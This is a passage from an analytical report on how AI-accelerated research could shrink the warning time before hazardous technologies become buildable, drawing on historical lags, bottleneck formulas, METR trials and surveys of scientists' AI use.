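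For medicine, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues published the standard study in 2008. They selected 32 treatments that had each been declared effective by a study from 1990 to 2004 with at least 1,000 citations, according to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008). For each treatment, they found the earliest publication or patent that described making or isolating it. The median time from that description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the sample took between 14 and 44 years, according to the passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*.

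Those 24 years are counted from a point when the substance already existed, so they are not comparable to a warning lead time. Chemists could make vitamin E decades before anyone claimed that it prevented heart disease. The time was spent finding a use, paying for trials and convincing doctors. New claims about old substances also raise the figure. The median was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later research contradicted or found to be smaller, and 17 years for the rest.

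Cancer drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply are a closer match, because the idea came before the treatment. Judah Folkman proposed the approach in 1971, and according to Science-Based Medicine, it took thirty years for doctors to have a therapy they could use in patients. Here too, researchers spent some of that time showing that the treatment was safe and effective, which someone building a weapon could skip.

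Other studies measure how quickly an existing technology spreads. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the first seller of each of 46 major product innovations in the United States had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute this mainly to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets. The equivalent for a hazard is the time between the first group being able to build it and the next. The figures do not apply directly to hazards, because a dangerous technology may have no market and its first builder may keep it secret. But AI systems that explain technical work to newcomers would also make skills easier to pass on.

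Worldwide adoption has accelerated even more. WIPO's *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives adoption times of 117 years for steamships and two years for 4G mobile networks. Generative AI had users in almost every country within days because the internet could already deliver it. Technologies that involve living things, new infrastructure or official approval still take a long time. WIPO found that genetically modified crops took an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval, including the time spent adapting plants to local soils and pests. Rules also affect how fast the crops spread after approval. Modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals.

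Not every lag is shrinking. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents cite research on human-computer interaction an average of 10.5 years after it appears, and that the median delay grew from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Part of that rise was unavoidable, because early patents had no old papers in the field to cite. But the age of the newest paper each patent cited also tended to rise.

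A hazard can do harm once a single working version exists, without passing a clinical trial, winning customers or spreading through an economy. Clancy allows 54 years for the benefits of an invention to reach the average person in the world, but points out that an engineered pandemic could spread in weeks or months. Figures that include approval and adoption therefore overstate how much warning people would get. The 10- and 20-year figures for the time from science to technology are more relevant, but they start from a published discovery, and a warning may come long before the discovery that makes the hazard possible.

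### The warnings that people remember

Lead time can be negative, as it was for chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers sold for decades before chemists warned that they could destroy ozone. A list of famous warnings leaves out most cases like this because nobody gave a warning in time. Suppose five hazards had lead times of 12, 9, 6, −5 and −20 years. The three foreseen in time average nine years, while all five average less than five months. The historical record can therefore make a decade of warning look normal even if many hazards came with none.

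Hindsight adds to this by making the warning date earlier. Once a technology works, historians look for the first person who described it, and they find Szilard or Burt. People at the time could not easily tell those ideas from others that led nowhere. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite an earlier study that avoided this problem by starting with 101 medical discoveries from 1979 to 1983 that seemed very promising, whether or not they later succeeded. By 2003, only five had led to a licensed treatment.

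A similar study of hazards would collect every specific warning from some past period and follow each one forward. It would include false alarms and warnings that are still open, such as those about mirror bacteria or quantum computers breaking common encryption. Leaving out the open cases makes the average gap look shorter than it is, because the longest waits are the least likely to have ended. This partly offsets the other biases, but nobody can say by how much without the missing cases. The study would still miss hazards that nobody foresaw, so researchers would also need to start from known harms and check whether anyone had warned of them.

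Even for the three hazards with good records, the time each took to become buildable depends heavily on the choice of warning date. The table measures that time from the early idea or debate and again from a later event that drew wide attention. It gives a range where experts could disagree about when the technology became feasible.

| Hazard | Warning date | Feasibility date | Gap | What ended the gap |
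|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, from Szilard's idea | 1933 | 1942 | 9 years | Discovery of fission, then money and pure materials |
| Chain reaction, from the news of fission | January 1939 | December 1942 | Just under 4 years | Money and pure materials |
| Gene drive, from Burt's proposal | 2003 | 2013 to 2015 | 10 to 12 years | CRISPR |
| Gene drive, from the CRISPR warning | July 2014 | 2013 to 2015 | 10 months at most, perhaps none | CRISPR, already in wide use |
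| Heritable editing, from the bioethics debate | 1980s | 2015 to 2018 | Roughly 25 to 40 years | CRISPR |
| Heritable editing, from the Washington summit | December 2015 | 2015 to 2018 | Under 3 years, perhaps none | One scientist's decision to go ahead |

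## Models of how faster research shortens the gap

Models of faster research start with how long a project would take people without AI, then estimate how much of that time AI would remove. The simplest models divide the project's total time by a single speed-up factor, while more realistic ones treat the slow steps separately.

### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover fission in mid-1926, the Manhattan Project begins that October, and the first bomb test follows early in 1927. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the time from discovery to test at 200 days, but a tenth of the true interval is about 240. On the same scale, the nine years between Szilard's idea and the reactor become eleven months.

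Political events speed up too. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

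In the invented example, the hazard can be built twelve years after it is foreseen, and the treaty takes eight years. If both happen ten times faster, the treaty is ready almost five months before the hazard can be built. If only the technology develops ten times faster, the treaty is almost seven years late. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something closer to the second outcome, even if AI advisers help people decide.

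They also argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In early 2025, the amount of work that AI systems could do was growing roughly 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold and the amount of AI that each unit of computing power could run was growing about tenfold. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

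Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time often duplicate one another's results. Using a standard economic model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, developers stop training larger models, but AI systems become 10,000 times more efficient and the computing power for running them grows 1,000-fold. Together, these gains multiply AI research effort by ten million, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

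The calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, the paper raises the required increase to 10,000-fold and still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The 10,000-fold figure is a guess, but the conservative scenario exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. The conclusion therefore depends less on the exact figure than on whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. The paper suggests that it could, for example by reusing old data, running simulations, and spending enormous effort on designing each experiment.

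Another of their replies is less convincing for hazards. They point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. But rapid progress in mathematics does not help someone whose project is waiting for cells to grow. Economists have a similar concern about research in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Aghion, Jones and others in which the steps that are hardest to improve become "weak links" and limit growth even after AI has automated much of the rest.

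### The bottleneck formula

The effect of a slow step is easy to calculate. Let *C* be the time that AI can compress, *N* the non-compressible time, and *s* the speed-up factor for the compressible part. Without AI, the project takes *C* + *N*. With AI, the compressible part takes *C*/*s* and the rest takes as long as before:

**Total time = *C*/*s* + *N***

The speed-up of the whole project is the old total time divided by the new one, or (*C* + *N*) / (*C*/*s* + *N*). As *s* grows, *C*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed (*C* + *N*)/*N*. If a tenth of the original time is non-compressible, the limit is tenfold.

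Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, from Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents, and treats human thought about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the portion that extra agents cannot speed up.

The table extends the earlier example of a ten-year project to other amounts of waiting and other speed-ups.

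| Non-compressible time | 2x | 10x | 100x | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 1 year | 5 weeks | No minimum |
| 1 year | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 4 years | 7 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |

With four years of waiting, doubling the speed of research saves three years, and going from 10x to 100x saves about six months more. Whether AI eventually makes research 10 or 100 times faster therefore matters little for such a project. Checking the four-year estimate would be more useful.

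*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses the formula to show how little a large gain in one task may speed up a whole project. In its chip design example, if engineers spend a fifth of their time writing the design and AI makes that stage 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so real projects can depart from it in either direction. A team that checks part of a design while writing the rest may finish sooner without doing less work. Writing designs faster does not help if finished designs are already waiting to be tested.

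### A three-year project in biology

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the formula to laboratory science. They divide a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Eight are mainly mental work, and the other is carrying out the experiments. Their example is a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are spent waiting for biological processes such as cell growth.

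Mental and physical work have different speed-up factors, so each gets its own term. If AI doubles the speed of both, the project takes 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months. If AI makes mental work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

| Mental work | Compressible physical work | Total | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 36 months | 1x |
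| 2x | 2x | 19.5 months | 1.8x |
| No AI | 25x | 27.4 months | 1.3x |
| 100x | No AI | 12.2 months | 3x |
| 100x | 25x | 3.6 months | 10x |

Waiting takes up 8 percent of the original project and 83 percent of the fastest version. Doing the remaining work infinitely fast would save only another 18 days. The tenfold speedup depends heavily on the assumed three months of waiting. If six of the twelve experimental months were waiting, the same speedup factors would shorten the project to about six and a half months, making it between five and six times faster.

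The speed-up factors come from a review by Hebenstreit and colleagues, who found 20 figures in 16 publications from the period up to March 2025. Most of the figures were either below 3 or much higher (above 10 for physical work and above 50 for mental work). From the lower group, they took 2 as a realistic estimate of how much the AI systems of the time could speed up a whole project. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper group and are for a future in which AI does expert-level research with little supervision.

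Some of the lower figures are for fairly ordinary work. Industry reports estimate that AI cuts the time and cost of early drug discovery by 25 to 50 percent. A robotic chemistry system took 72 hours instead of 120 to make 20 compounds.

The higher figures mostly describe narrow tasks or favourable conditions. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Another system, BioResearcher, went from literature search to computer experiments in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people. BioResearcher was therefore 150 to 300 times faster in elapsed time, which is the right measure for warning lead time, but 35 to 70 times faster if people's weeks are counted as 40 working hours. Much of the gain comes from working through nights and weekends.

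Laboratory figures often measure volume instead of speed. A robotic workflow ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as many as the estimated manual rate. It handled 16 samples at once, so each experiment did not have to run 40 times faster. Automated projects can also take much longer in practice than they potentially could. One protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, when conventional work would have taken six to twelve. Its developers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

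Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the 100-fold and 25-fold gains were plausible for a project each had led or coordinated. All seven who rated experiment design thought the figure was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for running experiments and for generating hypotheses. One researcher said that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had needed to measure an effect three months after treatment. The group was more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the figure plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing the paper.

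Eight people are a small sample, and they were judging a technology that nobody had used. But most of their doubts concern steps that someone building a hazard cannot avoid. That person would not need to publish and might ignore ethics review. Skipping these tasks would shorten the project even without AI, but they are among the tasks that AI could most easily speed up, so waiting would take up a larger share of the remaining time.

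### Reducing the number of tests

Non-compressible time is usually split across several rounds of testing, because researchers use the results of one test to plan the next. The total waiting time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Five successive two-month rounds of cell culture take ten months. An AI system that makes two of those rounds unnecessary saves four months, even though the cells grow no faster.

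Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out savings of this kind. They estimated how much faster AI could do today's research if it neither replaced experiments with simulations nor chose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Their estimate of 3.6 months is therefore not a strict minimum.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to illustrate that choosing better tests can speed up research only to a point. A simulated researcher looks for improvements by testing hypotheses, and the best version always picks the most promising hypothesis available. That version needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each test took one, which is about nine tests' worth of time in both cases. Perfect judgement removed the wasted tests, but the researcher still had to wait for the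 necessary ones. This limit follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence does not affect how long a test takes, so the result cannot show whether AI might invent a quicker test.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that faster thinking would shorten the gap even if experiments were slow. Very fast thinkers would notice that they spent most of their time waiting for results, and would work on that problem first. They might engineer bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that an AI could direct an experiment without waiting for people to carry out its instructions. Or they might take their ten best guesses about how something works and build a device that would work under any of them, without testing which guess was right.

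Skipping the tests works only if the right answer is among the ten guesses. In 1934, most physicists trying to explain Fermi's results would not have included a split nucleus in their guesses. The suggestion about faster experiments is more persuasive, because researchers often replace a slow method with a quicker one.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position between these views in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but doubts that it could deliver 100 years' worth in one year. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them with changes to learn what they cannot deduce. Over a longer period, however, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace tests on live animals, or find other ways around the delays, so the minimum time that applies to a one-year project may not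 apply to a ten-year one.

Amodei also argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people often could have made them earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The formula leaves out the time saved by making such a discovery earlier, because its list of steps is fixed.

### More researchers or faster steps

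AI can speed up research by adding researchers or by making each step quicker. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work. Szilard's plan to test all ninety-two elements was easy to divide, since ninety-two laboratories could have finished it in the time one test takes. Fermi's trial piles were harder to divide, because the group could learn something from each one about how to build the next.

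Adding laboratories shortens a project only if some of its experiments can run at the same time. If a device has 60 possible designs and each takes a month to test, one laboratory needs up to five years, while 60 laboratories need a month. But if the team needs 12 attempts and can plan each design only after seeing how the last one performed, the work takes a year even with 1,000 laboratories. Many projects involve both kinds of testing. For example, biologists can test different gene drives in separate cages at the same time, but a drive that takes 12 generations to spread will take that long in every cage.

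Running AI systems faster is different from running more of them. Amodei imagines systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would shorten the thinking time between tests even in a project that cannot be split into parallel tasks.

The distinction is a problem for the calculation that yields a century of progress in a decade. Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort, but they also assume that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone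 would have to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds the ability to divide and combine research as a separate input. If this ability improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, progress may still take off, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured which case is realistic.

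AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. But copies of one model also share its mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of an AI system that shared the assumptions of the 1930s uranium laboratories might have done no better than those laboratories.

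### When AI arrives partway through

AI may begin to speed up research only after the warning. In the earlier example, the warning comes in 2030, the treaty is expected in 2038 and the hazard is expected to become feasible in 2042. Suppose that AI has no effect until 2034, when eight years of work remain, two of them non-compressible. If AI then makes the other six years of work three times faster, they take two years, and the hazard becomes feasible in 2038, just as the treaty takes effect. Negotiators who had planned on a four-year margin would learn halfway through the negotiations that they had none. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the hazard becomes feasible in the middle of 2036, before the treaty takes effect.

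In this example, even an infinite speed-up could not move the date earlier than 2036, because four years have already passed and two more are spent waiting. The later AI arrives, the less of the original lead time it can remove. But it can still remove most of the time that remains, which matters more to anyone still preparing.

The speed-up factor may also grow during the project. Suppose ten years of compressible work remain at the human pace, and AI doubles the pace after two years and doubles it again two years later. Researchers finish two years' worth of work in the first two years and four years' worth in the next two. The remaining four years' worth takes one year at four times the human pace, so the project takes five years. A planner who assumed the original pace would continue would expect ten years, and one who applied the final pace to the whole project would expect two and a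 half.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a speedup that grows over time to forecast how long it would take to get from an AI system that outperforms the best programmers to one that outperforms the best AI researchers. They guessed that people working without AI would most likely need about four years, with a 15 percent chance of no gap at all. They expected AI to make progress 5 times faster at the start of the gap and 25 times faster at the end. Their simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or just under four months. A constant speedup of 5 would have shortened four years to almost ten months, and a constant speedup of 25 to about two months.

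They assumed that AI would make coding about 100 times faster, but estimated that AI research as a whole would be only 5 times faster at the start of the gap, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that these limits can ease as AI takes over more tasks, because each software improvement then speeds up a larger share of the work. Long training runs might still slow progress.

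Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their inputs rest largely on intuition. A group of four other forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years, nearly twice as long. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast eight months later, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. Small early speed-ups can therefore move a forecast by years, because they determine when the larger ones begin.

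Forecasters have also disagreed about whether AI progress will accelerate sharply. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting generally. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent for scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. These estimates are for AI research, where experiments run on computers, so they are weak evidence of how soon biology would speed up.

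Work that needs new factories or equipment may speed up later still. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some technologies might not accelerate until robots have greatly expanded the physical infrastructure for experiments. The time until someone can build a hazard that depends on such a technology could seem unaffected by AI for years and then shrink very quickly.

### Estimates for specific technologies

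Applying any of these models to a real hazard requires listing the steps and estimating how long each would take. Hardly anyone does this, according to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but not about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop with AI's help. It proposes defining one technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. The only public example Epoch AI could name was a study of energy production by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that robots might be able to double in size every few weeks.

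People have sometimes worked out what a future technology would require. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a global system of communications satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful predictions and that the failures might look much worse. Both men also showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it would happen.

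Analysts would not need to understand superintelligent AI to make a useful estimate of how long it would take to build something. If a billion AI workers who matched the best human experts could build it in three years, a billion smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast, so three years would be an upper limit. If the expert-level workers could not build it in that time, smarter ones still might, by finding a way the experts missed. For a weapon, however, a plan detailed enough to produce a good estimate might also help someone build it.

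### Slow adoption and the first builder

Some researchers think these models exaggerate the importance of faster research because society takes so long to use new technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society transforms. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such delays as permanent, and want researchers to study how to make drug testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI, like electricity and the internet, as a "normal" technology even though it can transform society.

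The argument is persuasive for benefits that depend on many people changing how they work, but it applies less to the feasibility date, which depends only on the first capable builder.

Suppose that 100 laboratories start using a powerful research tool at random times over ten years. On average, a laboratory starts after five years, but the first starts after about five weeks. If only five of the hundred have the other skills needed to build the hazard, the first of those five starts after about 20 months on average. The typical laboratory's adoption time is therefore a large overestimate of the delay before a capable laboratory has the tool. With embryo editing, one scientist went ahead with a pregnancy even though most others who could have attempted one held back.

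How widely researchers adopt AI still affects how soon a hazard can first be built. Builders rely on other people's discoveries, equipment and supplies, which may arrive sooner if many laboratories use AI. If most microbiologists are slow to use it, the next tool like CRISPR may come later. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight biomedical researchers, who all thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit acceleration at least moderately. Building a hazard on the scale of the atomic bomb also requires a large organisation, which adds delays.

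Kapoor and colleagues raise another doubt. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If AI performs well only on tasks whose results are easy to check, choosing a direction and recognising a dead end may remain slow, which would limit a single laboratory as much as a whole field.

They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. More groups could then attempt a build, and it would be more likely that at least one of them adopted the tools early. Defences often depend on much wider adoption. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders for dangerous sequences, but a builder can instead use a supplier that does not screen. Slow adoption would delay this kind of protection without necessarily delaying the first builder.

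## Measurements of how much AI speeds up research

The bottleneck formula depends on how much faster AI makes the compressible work and how much of the project AI cannot compress. Researchers have estimated the speedup in timed trials, inside an AI company, in surveys and in single projects. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a claim of six months' work done in a day. The highest figures come from short digital tasks or from users' own estimates. Figures from timed work and laboratory work are much lower.

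### Timed trials

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so the programmers could not save the easy tasks for AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, and METR later noted that they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

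METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, a speed-up factor of 1.22. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, a factor of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some off too. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, so the data left out a tenfold gain. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy,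 and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

The developers missing from the trials matter for warning lead time because the first group able to build a hazard may use AI far more heavily than the average trial participant. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which it chooses the tasks.

Laboratory biology has fewer trials, and they mostly measure whether people succeed instead of how long they take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use AI chatbots, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the results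 across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial tested mid-2025 models with beginners, so it is weak evidence about what a skilled lab could do with late-2026 models. But it suggests that beginners in the laboratory lack more than good written advice.

### AI research at Anthropic

A trial of single tasks cannot show whether a whole organisation is moving faster. METR tried to assess this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

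The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

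Unreleased models account for part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some forecasters had expected much less; Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

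METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which METR had agreed could redact anything non-public, removed estimates of progress in algorithms, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR staff saw the redacted material and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

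The redactions also affected how people understood Anthropic's earlier public statement, in August, that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold, so it mattered whether 1.97 was rounded up to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

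A doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to this gain in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must now arrive three times as fast to double the total.
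2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experimental computing power takes nine times as much work (the square of three).
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in researchers' work has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

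Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten by now. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but METR's 2025 study of programmers showed that such reports can be far from the truth. Cotra's model also assumes that extra work can partly replace experiments. If it were harder to substitute one for the other, the same doubling would require an even larger gain in work, or would be impossible.

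If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in researchers' work produced only a twofold gain in progress, in a field whose experiments run on computers. In biology or physics, researchers may also have to wait for cells, instruments and materials. AI companies can score a new model on thousands of questions within hours, and METR's figures cover only well-specified tasks of this kind. METR is uncertain how closely these figures track broader abilities. The assessment therefore provides little direct evidence of how fast a laboratory could build an organism, though better models may help that laboratory later.

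### What scientists report and what they use AI for

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. A scientist who now does 40 hours' work in 33 has a speed-up factor of about 1.2. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day, so low adoption can't fully explain this modest figure.

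Technical workers report larger gains. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

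OpenAI has surveyed scientists on a question closer to lead time. It asked them to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), nearly all of the 250 respondents expected AI to bring it sooner. These are forecasts that have not yet been tested.

Usage records avoid some of the problems with memory and enthusiasm. Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues sorted about 207,000 research sessions by task for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis made up 34 percent of sessions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and 48 percent with Claude Code, its programming tool. Scientists hardly used either for the fifth of tasks at which the study rated AI least capable, a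 group that includes most physical work. They also rarely used AI to generate ideas or collect data, the tasks that 528 surveyed researchers considered most important.

In the same study's model, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double if scientists used today's AI wherever it could help. A Chinese account, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), adds that AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38 percent. These figures are consistent with a doubling, because output doubles if AI takes over half of the hours and people spend the freed time on the other half. At 38 percent, output would rise to about 1.6 times its current level.

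If AI could do every step that isn't physical, output in the two computational fields would rise 15- or 16-fold. Under the bottleneck formula, a 16-fold limit means that about 6 percent of a field's work is physical. A field where half the work is physical could at most double its output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) also identifies laboratory work as the constraint in biology and chemistry. The study presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as predictions of when or whether they will happen.

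### From ideas to testing

AI has already shifted some of the delay in research to a later stage. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI speeds up quantitative and computational work, but ideas then wait for physical experiments and checking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports the same contrast.

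Suppose a laboratory used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test them all. With AI it thinks of 40 but still tests 20. After three years it has 60 untested hypotheses and as many results as it would have had without AI. It gains only if AI also helps it choose the better 20 to test each year. For someone trying to build a hazard, a long backlog need not be a problem, since one correct idea near the top of the list is enough. The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the number of ideas, and surveys about hours saved do not measure that quality.

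Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that researchers spend some of the hours AI saves them verifying its output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Some of those follow-ups were requests for clarification or revision, which people also make of human assistants.

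Google DeepMind describes agents that search the literature, query databases and organise analyses in minutes instead of hours or days. This saves researchers time, but if the next experiment takes three months, finishing these tasks a day earlier brings the result forward by only one day.

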